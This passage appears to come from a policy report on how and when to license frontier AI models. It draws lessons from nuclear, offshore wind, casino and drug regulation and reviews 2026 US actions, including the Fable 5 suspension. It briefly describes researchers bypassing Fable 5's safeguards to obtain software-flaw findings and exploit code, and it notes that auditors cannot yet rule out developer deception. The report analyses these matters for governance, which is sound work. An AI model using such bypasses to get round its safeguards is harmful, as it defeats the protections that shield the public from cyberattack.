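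Having the state study a site avoids the problem in the earlier comparison, where approving before allocating made every developer pay for work that only one of them would use. Suppose five companies want a site, and studying it costs 10. If each studies it before bidding, they spend 50 in total. If only the winner studies it, as with an American lease, the total is 10, but the companies bid with little information. If the state studies it once and publishes the results, the total is still 10 and everyone bids with good information.

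Dutch bids fell quickly under this system. In July 2016 DONG Energy (now Ørsted) won the first two Borssele sites by offering to sell power at €72.70 per megawatt-hour, excluding the grid connection. Five months later the winning price for the next two sites was €54.50. In March 2018 Vattenfall won two other sites without subsidy. DONG's wind farm was fully running in late 2020, a little over four years after the award, compared with nine years from Vineyard Wind's lease to its first power.

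The Dutch process was only one reason for these results. Turbines were getting larger and interest rates were low, and Denmark and Germany also received very low bids at about that time. The Netherlands had an established supply industry, while the United States had almost none. The nine years in the American case also include surveys and reviews that Dutch officials carry out before a tender, so the total time differs by less than those dates suggest. A ready permit is also no use if the project loses money. A Dutch tender in 2025 attracted no bids after costs rose and demand for the power became less certain.

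### The stop-work orders of 2025

The US government has also stopped offshore wind projects after approving them. In April 2025 the Interior Department ordered the Norwegian company Equinor to halt construction of Empire Wind, off New York, which the previous administration had approved. Equinor put the cost of the delay at up to $50 million a week. The department lifted the order in May, but in August it stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete. A federal judge let work resume a month later. In December the department suspended five projects, citing national security, and within weeks judges began allowing construction to restart.

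Financing had already become harder. Earlier that August, Ørsted, which co-owns Revolution Wind, announced that it would raise 60 billion Danish kroner (about $9 billion) from shareholders after failing to sell part of another American project, Sunrise Wind, on acceptable terms. Potential buyers now had to consider that a government might stop an approved wind farm halfway through construction.

These offshore wind projects had their approvals before they installed turbines, so reversing the order of leasing and approval would not have protected them. A developer needs to know when it will get an approval and what could reopen it. For AI, a regulator must be able to suspend a model when the regulator learns of a new danger. If it can also suspend models without saying why, an early approval will do little to lower the cost of finance.

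### Checking casino owners before choosing among them

Massachusetts legalised casinos in 2011, allowing one slot-machine hall and up to three resorts, with at most one resort per region. Its gaming commission first checked each applicant's finances, business record and owners to decide whether it was suitable. Only suitable applicants could compete in the second phase, which covered the proposed building, its economic benefits and its effects on the surrounding area. Eleven applicants each paid $400,000 for the first phase.

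One of them was the owner of the Plainridge racecourse, who wanted the slots licence. The commission found the owner unsuitable in August 2013, citing how a former president of the track had taken cash from it. Penn National Gaming, which had passed its own suitability check, then took over the project, won the licence in February 2014 and opened the slots hall in 2015. The commission had removed an unsuitable owner before construction began, and the project kept its site.

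Caesars Entertainment left the contest at the same stage. It had planned to run a casino at Suffolk Downs, a Boston racetrack, as the track's partner. In October 2013 investigators recommended finding Caesars unsuitable, partly because of its deal with a hotel company, one of whose investors had alleged links to organised crime. Caesars withdrew at the racetrack's request. Suffolk Downs found another partner and stayed in the contest, but eventually lost.

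The winner in the Boston area, Wynn Resorts, had passed its suitability check in December 2013. In 2018 the commission learned that company executives had known of sexual misconduct allegations against the founder, Steve Wynn, and had not disclosed them. Wynn denied the allegations and left the company. When the commission ruled in April 2019, Wynn Resorts had nearly finished building a $2.6 billion casino. The commission fined the company $35 million, about 1.3% of the casino's cost, and let it keep the licence. Wynn's departure gave the commission a reason to do so, but revoking the licence would also have been far more disruptive than rejecting an applicant in 2013.

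### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Nuclear plants may not be the closest match for AI. Stix and colleagues considered reactor research along with drugs, aircraft and other dangerous products. They gave most attention to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, because the harm these spread is more like harm from AI in its speed, scale and irreversibility. The table compares frontier models with the sectors in this section on the features that matter most for when to approve them.

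| Feature | Nuclear plants | Offshore wind farms | Casinos | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the product | One design runs for decades | One site and layout for decades | Owner and building change slowly | New tools and prompts change what a model can do |
| Maturity of the tests | Detailed, with agreed pass marks | Established surveys | Audits and background checks | No reliable measure of catastrophic risk |
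| Reversing deployment | Operators can shut a reactor, but cannot recall radiation | Owners can stop or remove turbines | The state can close a casino | Developers can switch off hosted models, but cannot recall published weights |
| Speed of new versions | Amendments every few weeks at Vogtle, on one basic design | Few changes once built | Few changes after opening | New models several times a year |
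| Number of applicants | A few at a time | Several for a good site | Eleven in Massachusetts | Five to ten US developers |

A full combined licence would suit AI badly because it requires a nearly complete design and a list of tests whose results everyone accepts. A developer about to train a frontier model has neither. It is closer to PRDC in 1956 or Dow today, which have a general design and some problems they hope to solve along the way. The regulator could still use a similar list of pass marks for what an inspector can check before training, such as protection against theft.

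Review times are also a problem. Even the NRC's improved target of 180 days for a licence amendment is more than three times the seven weeks between two of Anthropic's major releases in autumn 2026. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI, and conclude that Congress would need to pass a new law before an agency could license it. Letting developers make routine updates without approval would help, but officials would have to choose carefully which changes count as routine. At Vogtle, they required permission for too many trivial details. AI regulators could more easily make the opposite mistake of exempting too much, because a small change to a model or its tools can have large effects.

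PRDC's licence would have required it to raise the reactor's power gradually, with a public hearing at each step. A developer that hosts its own model can expand access in a similar way. A developer that publishes the weights cannot reduce access again, so the safety finding has to be as firm before release as Douglas wanted it to be before construction.

The casino process transfers more easily to AI, because companies change more slowly than models and there are few frontier developers to examine. A regulator could investigate each developer's finances, security and record of reporting incidents before deciding who may compete for a scarce deployment right. It would have to repeat the investigation, because executives can conceal what the first one is meant to find, as Wynn's did. It would also need to test each model separately, because an honest and well-run company can still build a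 dangerous model.

The Dutch method is harder to copy. All bidders for a wind site need the same facts about the seabed, but each AI developer brings a different model, so the state cannot do one safety study for all of them. It could instead pay for things that all developers need, such as secure testing facilities, expert knowledge of biological weapons and standard ways of measuring dangerous capabilities. If five developers would each spend 10 on the same facility, a shared one costing 20 would save 30. Sharing would also let the regulator compare the developers' results on equal terms.

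## Keeping refusal possible after money has been spent

Once a developer has spent heavily on a system, refusing approval destroys something valuable, which makes it harder for the regulator to refuse. Justice Douglas feared this in the 1961 reactor case. In the three-developer example, the regulator lost 44 by refusing if no rival had started building, but 16 if rivals were ready. The developer is also in a weaker position because it can't get its money back, so it will accept demands it would have rejected at the start, which economists call the hold-up problem.

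Suppose a developer spends 60 on a system that will earn 100. Before building, it would accept conditions costing up to 40. Afterwards it would accept conditions costing up to 100, because it would earn nothing if refused a licence. An official could use this to demand a favour that costs the developer 50, such as free use of the system by government departments. A developer that foresaw the demand would expect to lose 10 and would not build. But a regulator may also make a late demand for a good reason, such as a danger nobody knew about when the developer started. It is hard to write rules that stop officials extracting favours but still let them respond to new dangers.

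### How much one developer has committed

Anthropic's filings for its 2026 share sale show how large the sums have become. In a confidential version that Reuters saw in September, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). About 80% of that, $414 billion, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A public version dated November 10 listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). The two totals are not directly comparable because the later one runs to 2045. About half of it, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

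Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) covers a version filed eight days earlier, in which the total was $895.4 billion. Of that, $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, finished facilities or regulatory approvals.

Refusing one model would waste only a small part of this money. Anthropic uses a single pool of computing for training, research and serving customers, and customers have wanted more than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a regulator refused a new model, the company could use the same chips to serve its older ones. It would lose the money it spent training the refused model and the extra revenue that model would have earned.

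An order to stop all of Anthropic's models would do far more damage. The company has $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, or about $1.4 billion a week if the payments are evenly spread. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can often cut their usage with little or no notice. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. That would cover about two years of payments at the same rate, so a regulator would have reason to doubt a claim that a few weeks' suspension would ruin the company.

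Other companies would also press for approval. UA.News reports that the chip supplier Broadcom has guaranteed part of the financing for equipment that Anthropic leases, and could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic failed to pay. AI stocks had produced nearly three quarters of the year's gains in the S&P 500, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A regulator that refused a major model might face objections from banks and pension funds as well as from the developer.

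Developers can prepare for a refusal as they would for weak demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. But a developer that expects the regulator to give in when large sums are at stake has a reason to commit more money, because each new contract makes refusal less likely. The protections therefore have to be in place before developers sign contracts.

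### Standards and deadlines

A safety standard published before developers spend money protects them from new demands later. It also lets the regulator justify a refusal by pointing to a failed test instead of defending a personal judgement. But a standard written when training starts may omit a danger that researchers discover a year later. The regulator could therefore keep the standard fixed from the start of training unless it publishes evidence of a new danger, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats certified reactor designs.

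The government could also pay part of the cost of late demands, to discourage frivolous ones. If it paid half of the 50 in the example above, the developer would make a profit of 15 instead of losing 10. However, a regulator with a tight budget might then drop necessary demands.

Deadlines protect developers from a regulator that gets its way by stalling. The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. Under the 1938 US drug law, a firm could generally start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking for more evidence, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that the FDA had to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

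Suppose an AI regulator misses its deadline for 10% of systems, 40% of all systems are unsafe, and each unsafe system would cause 100 units of harm if released. If a missed deadline counts as approval, 4% of applications lead to the release of an unsafe system, for an expected harm of 4 units per application. If it counts as refusal until the review is finished, 6% of applications involve a safe system that is delayed. When each safe system is worth 100 units and the delay destroys a tenth of that, the expected loss is only 0.6 units per application. A missed deadline should therefore count as refusal, unless the delay would destroy more than two thirds of a safe system's value.

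That rule lets the regulator stall, so missing a deadline should have some other consequence for it. The regulator might have to refund its fee and give the application to a second team, or a court might set a final date. The review period should start only when the application is complete, since otherwise a developer could submit half its evidence and wait.

### When the developer pays

When a developer pays for a deployment right affects how hard it will fight for approval. In the original example, a system costs 20 to build, the right is worth 100, and 40% of systems fail. The government can charge a nonrefundable 30 at allocation, or charge 30 only on approval. The table compares these with two other arrangements.

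| Payment | Developer's total loss if refused | What approval is worth once the system is built | Developer's expected profit | Government's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at allocation, never returned | 50 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 due only on approval | 20 | 70 | 22 | 18 |
| 50 due only on approval | 20 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 at allocation, returned only on approval | 50 | 130 | 28 | 12 |

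If the developer pays 30 at allocation, that money is gone whatever the regulator decides, so approval is worth 100. If the 30 is due only on approval, approval is worth 70. A lobbying campaign that raised the chance of approval by ten percentage points would then be worth 7 to the developer instead of 10. Postponing payment also cuts the developer's loss from a refusal from 50 to 20.

The developer's profit is higher partly because it pays less on average, but the government can correct for that. A charge of 50 on approval raises the same expected revenue as 30 at allocation and leaves the developer with the same expected profit, but it halves what the developer gains if a refusal becomes an approval. That gain is largest under the last arrangement in the table, which resembles a fine for failing.

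Late payment attracts bidders who can't afford to lose, as the C block sale showed. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve, because the government collects nothing after a refusal. A refundable deposit solves only the first problem. The developer pays 30 at allocation and gets it back if the regulator refuses the system. This proves that the developer has the money and leaves its incentives almost unchanged. The developer does lose the use of the money for two years, which at 8% a year costs about 5 and raises its loss on refusal from 20 to 25.

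The law could reduce the government's own incentive to approve by sending the payment to the general treasury and setting the regulator's budget separately. Treasury officials would still want the money, so they should have no part in the safety decision. A developer that hid test results or made no serious attempt to qualify should lose its deposit.

### Bonds, liability and insurance

Liability can make a developer less eager to win approval for a dangerous system. Suppose approval is worth 100 to a developer and the system has an expected harm of 30. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, approval would be worth only 70. But suppose the expected harm comes from a 1% chance of a disaster costing 3,000, and the developer has assets of 500. It can lose no more than 500, so it expects to pay only 5, and approval is worth 95.

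A bond sets money aside for victims in advance, but only as much as the developer or its guarantor can raise. Insurance could cover more. If an insurer covered the whole 3,000 for a fair premium of 30, approval would again be worth 70. But insurance creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to be careful when someone else will pay.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can fund safety research, charge riskier clients more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. These efforts can help most when companies would otherwise be too careless, for instance because they couldn't pay for the damage, expect a government bailout or are racing for market share. How much insurers then achieve depends on the type of risk, client and insurer, and on how insurers compete. Trout finds insurance most promising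 for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers already punish sellers of faulty products.

Frontier AI clearly needs the help, because developers are racing, their founders tend to be optimistic, and safety research is expensive for the company that pays for it but useful to its rivals. It is much less clear that insurers can provide that help. They usually exclude catastrophic risks, and critics of regulation by insurance point to cases where competing insurers undercharged to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

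Trout concludes that the benefits won't arrive without a law requiring a few major developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophic risks. They would preferably buy it from one specialised insurer that they own jointly, and no developer could use an insurer that it alone owned. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, and joint ownership would give each developer a reason to watch the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

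The insurance market may also be too small. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A law requiring full cover might therefore amount to a ban. With a lower limit, the price of insurance would not reflect the worst outcomes. In the example, a policy of 1,000 on top of the developer's own 500 would leave half of the expected harm uncovered.

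Even limited insurance cover could support a regulator under political pressure, because an insurer with its own money at risk may decline to cover a system that officials are reluctant to refuse. But if cover is compulsory, an insurer that declines is in effect refusing the licence, so the developer would need a way to challenge that decision.

### Assessors and who pays them

An independent assessor gives the regulator evidence that is harder to dismiss as political, and gives the developer some protection against invented objections. Neither benefit lasts if the developer chooses and pays the assessor. If an assessor earns 5 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for ten years, an unfavourable finding could cost it 50.

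*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. Auditors would choose their own criteria, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The simplest would be a levy on all developers, with the regulator assigning the assessors. An assessor could then lose work by annoying the regulator, so the regulator should assign them by lot.

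Independent assessors don't help much if the developer controls what they see. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. There are also too few auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from wider auditing.

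### Passing on a refused right

Letting a refused developer's right pass to the next in line makes it easier for the regulator to refuse, as the earlier comparison showed. But this protects the refused developer only if it can recover some of its costs, most easily by leasing its computing capacity to the developer that replaces it. How easily it can lease that capacity depends on the hardware. A credit analyst quoted by UA.News thinks Google's specialised chips would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's, because fewer companies are set up to use them.

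A deadline for using the right stops developers from leaving it idle, but it also encourages haste. The regulator could pause the countdown while it reviews a system and extend the deadline for safety work that an assessor has confirmed.

### Suspension after release

A regulator that can suspend a system can correct a mistaken approval, so the first decision matters less. The New Republic reports that Anthropic told investors it might discover new capabilities only after release and have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense". But suspending a system becomes harder as more people depend on it.

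Developers could reduce users' dependence on a new version by keeping the previous approved version ready to run. If the new version is worth 100 to users and the old one 80, they lose 20 instead of 100 when the new one is suspended. The regulator should also be able to suspend part of a system, such as its access to outside tools, or to stop new customers from joining. None of this works if the model's weights have been published or the old version has the same fault.

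Officials might use the power to suspend a deployment to extract favours from developers. To limit this risk, an emergency suspension could take effect at once but lapse after a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless the regulator published its evidence and renewed the order. A regulator with weak evidence might let the order lapse even though the danger was real, so the law should allow renewal on reasonable suspicion for a limited period.

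### Reasons and appeals

Written reasons make it harder to refuse a system for political purposes. They also protect an honest regulator, because a minister who wants a different result has to answer the evidence in public. Some of that evidence, such as a method for getting around safeguards against biological weapons, will be too dangerous to publish. The regulator could give it to a small panel with security clearance and publish a summary.

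The law must specify whether a developer may deploy while it appeals. Allowing this would defeat the purpose of the refusal, since a month of use could do irreversible harm. But if the system stays off the market, a slow appeal costs the developer almost as much as losing. A specialist panel that had to rule within, say, 30 days would limit that cost. The panel should decide whether the evidence supports the refusal under the published standard, and disregard the money already spent. Even so, a regulator that can afford few court cases may avoid refusing the developers with the most lawyers.

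### Legal limits in the United States

An American licensing law would have to survive legal challenges from companies with a great deal at stake. Mark and Scher think an agency would need a new law, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic and political importance. The amount developers have committed would make the economic importance easy to prove.

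The other main challenge would rest on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed that software could be speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine rather than communicating with people. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms and the text people produce with a model, but not the model's weights.

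A developer could reply that publishing weights shares knowledge, because researchers learn from studying them. It could add that a regulator who tests what a chatbot will tell users about viruses is judging the content of speech. The government would answer that weights operate a machine, and that refusing a license because a system can break into computers concerns what the system does.

If courts did treat models as speech, licensing would be a prior restraint, a rule that requires the government's permission before someone speaks. Mark and Scher argue that licensing would probably survive even then, because courts accept administrative schemes with procedural safeguards. They say the government could justify making AI research secret, by contrast, only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

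The safeguards could restrict how Congress designs a licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt court review, and put the burden of proof on the censor. A law that set no time limit and treated the regulator's silence as a refusal would be vulnerable. A rule requiring the developer to prove its system safe would be vulnerable too, although it protects the regulator best when the evidence is uncertain. The Court has been less demanding of permit schemes that ignore the content of speech. A licensing law would therefore be easier to defend if it based refusals on dangerous capabilities and poor security rather than on a model's opinions.

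Due process is a smaller obstacle. It requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away something a person is entitled to. Mark and Scher consider the risk negligible but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This matters most if allocation comes before safety approval, because the winner could argue that it already owns something valuable. Regulators should therefore specify that the allocated right carries no entitlement to safety approval.

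Withdrawing a licence needs more procedure than refusing one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to comply first. The agency may skip that step if public health or safety requires it, and an emergency suspension of a model would depend on this exception.

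## How AI releases are approved now, and the proposals to change it

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market without notice. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI, so officials used export controls. Ten days earlier President Donald Trump had signed an order that created a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licence requirement. Over the following weeks, officials also influenced when OpenAI released its next model and who got it first, while insisting that developers needed no permission.

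### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on June 2, creates a two-step review. First, officials measure a model's hacking abilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this ruling while the model is in development. Second, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners.

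The 30 days therefore end at limited release. The order sets no maximum time between limited and general release, and it does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at finding software flaws but excellent at designing biological viruses would not meet the definition.

A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Suppose a model earns its revenue evenly over 26 weeks before a better one replaces it, and each day of review is a day of lost sales. A 14-day review would then cost 8% of the revenue, a 30-day review 16%, and a 90-day review 49%. The losses would be smaller if the developer could finish its own safety work during the review or if rivals had to wait too.

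Before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. That disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

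### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend their software. The export ban described earlier followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found the way around Fable's safeguards.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5.21 p.m. on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern.

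The administration was reportedly concerned that China might gain access to Mythos-level abilities (RANE, in *U.S.: Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026)). It also believed that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). There was good reason to worry, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable is the same model, only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public.

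Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique achieved very little. The technique got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but the government published no evidence against the results. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after Anthropic improved them. The tests could not rule out that someone would find a broader way around the safeguards, and by June 12 the public had had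 the model for only three days.

Suppose suspending a model does 1 unit of harm, and a complete failure of its safeguards would do 1,000. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is above 0.1%. Nearly any report of a weakness could justify suspension on that basis. Anthropic raised a similar objection, arguing that if officials treated every narrow bypass this way, they would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. The calculation and the objection can both be right. An emergency power has to allow action on weak evidence, so the main check on it has to be a limit on how long officials can rely on that evidence.

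The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If the law had contained the 14-day limit suggested in the previous section, the Commerce Department would have had to publish its evidence by June 26 or let the suspension lapse. That day, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after adding a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests from programmers.

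Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models, according to DW. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff, and a significant amount of computing for testing and research. These promises would help a regulator with few resources, and Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing. But a company whose best product is off the market can't easily refuse such requests, so this is another example of the hold-up problem.

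### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 25, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

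OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* places the model below the company's highest level of cyber risk. It also concedes that tests cannot cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

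The limited release began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on July 9, after what Altman described as a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026).

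Officials disagreed about whether this was approval. When Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that OpenAI had a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". According to CyberScoop, Lutnick had written a week earlier that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI was free to refuse the request in June, but the government had just shut down its main rival's best models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) therefore calls the programme voluntary "in name only".

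The two interventions delayed access by similar amounts, 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6. But Anthropic had to withdraw a model that customers had already begun to rely on, while GPT-5.6 had no public users when the government intervened, and OpenAI could tell customers to expect a general release within weeks. Developers can plan around an early request more easily than a sudden suspension, even if neither has a clear legal basis.

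### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review, and they finished by the deadline at the start of August. They briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, but did not plan to publish the framework (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026)). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

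According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the government would store models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later reported that the final version of the framework contained no process for reporting incidents to the public.

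The government has good reason to keep its hacking benchmarks secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn what officials can detect. But it could publish the procedure, including who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can object. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a fear that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the review. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter urging Trump to release the framework.

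Critics on both left and right describe the result as de facto licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it looked more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. The left-leaning Center for American Progress is concerned about favouritism, such as a president secretly giving one political party early access to the latest models before an election and denying it to the other. It also accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way, and that the government may sometimes need such a power.

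The government has few people to do the testing. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. At $250,000 per employee, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. At the rate given in the previous section, Anthropic alone owes its computing suppliers about $10 million every 75 minutes. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. That might bring the centre more money, but critics fear it could lead the centre to soften findings that embarrass the industry.

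In October the centre, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. One is for developers to assess the risks before each training run and start only when their leaders are satisfied (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026)). This is the closest the federal government has come to a check before training, but the developer decides whether to start.

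### The Accord and its deadlines

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

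The Accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company promises to monitor its models for biological, chemical and hacking threats during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

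The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on December 3. By December 31 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for their technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

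The Accord applies earlier than the June order, because it covers training, and it covers more kinds of danger. But a company can receive a damning audit and release its model the next day. The company also hires its own auditor, which creates the conflict of interest described in the previous section. The Accord doesn't limit the speed of development either, which is why it would not slow a race in Gan's model.

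### What officials approve, and who can object

American practice answers the question of timing better than the other questions a licensing regime has to answer. Officials saw GPT-5.6 before its release, when a delay would cause fairly little disruption. They also used a limited release to continue testing, as they could under a staged permit. But the government has no say before training or internal use, so it cannot stop theft or misuse inside the company before a developer asks for a review.

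The NSA's threshold determines which models the review covers, but there is no public standard for what a developer must show to pass. A developer deciding whether to spend more on safeguards therefore cannot estimate how much that would improve its chances of passing. As the earlier example showed, this uncertainty can make worthwhile safety work unprofitable.

Several officials and offices share the decision. The NSA director sets the threshold, CAISSI runs tests, White House offices make requests and the commerce secretary controls exports. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6 before its release. Such joint approval could prevent a late dispute between agencies like the one over the C band. But a developer may satisfy one office and still not know whether another will object.

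Current practice makes only early access scarce, and officials choose who gets it. Section 2 of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help with access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it gives no method for choosing among them. The first release of GPT-5.6 had only about 20 places, so companies had strong reason to lobby for one.

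A developer has almost no way to appeal. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind Commerce Department export controls, exempts those controls from the usual rules on judicial review of agency decisions. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but that would take far longer than the 18 days the controls lasted, and Anthropic negotiated instead.

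### China and the European Union

Since August 2023, interim measures in China have required a company to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing, so the process works as an approval requirement. The tests focus heavily on political content. A national standard asks developers to show, for example, that their model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The measures don't cover models that a company only develops or uses internally, so they offer no protection against theft or internal misuse. They also don't limit how many companies can pass. China therefore has a working system of approval before release, but its main purpose is to control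 political content, which other governments would not want a licensing system to do.

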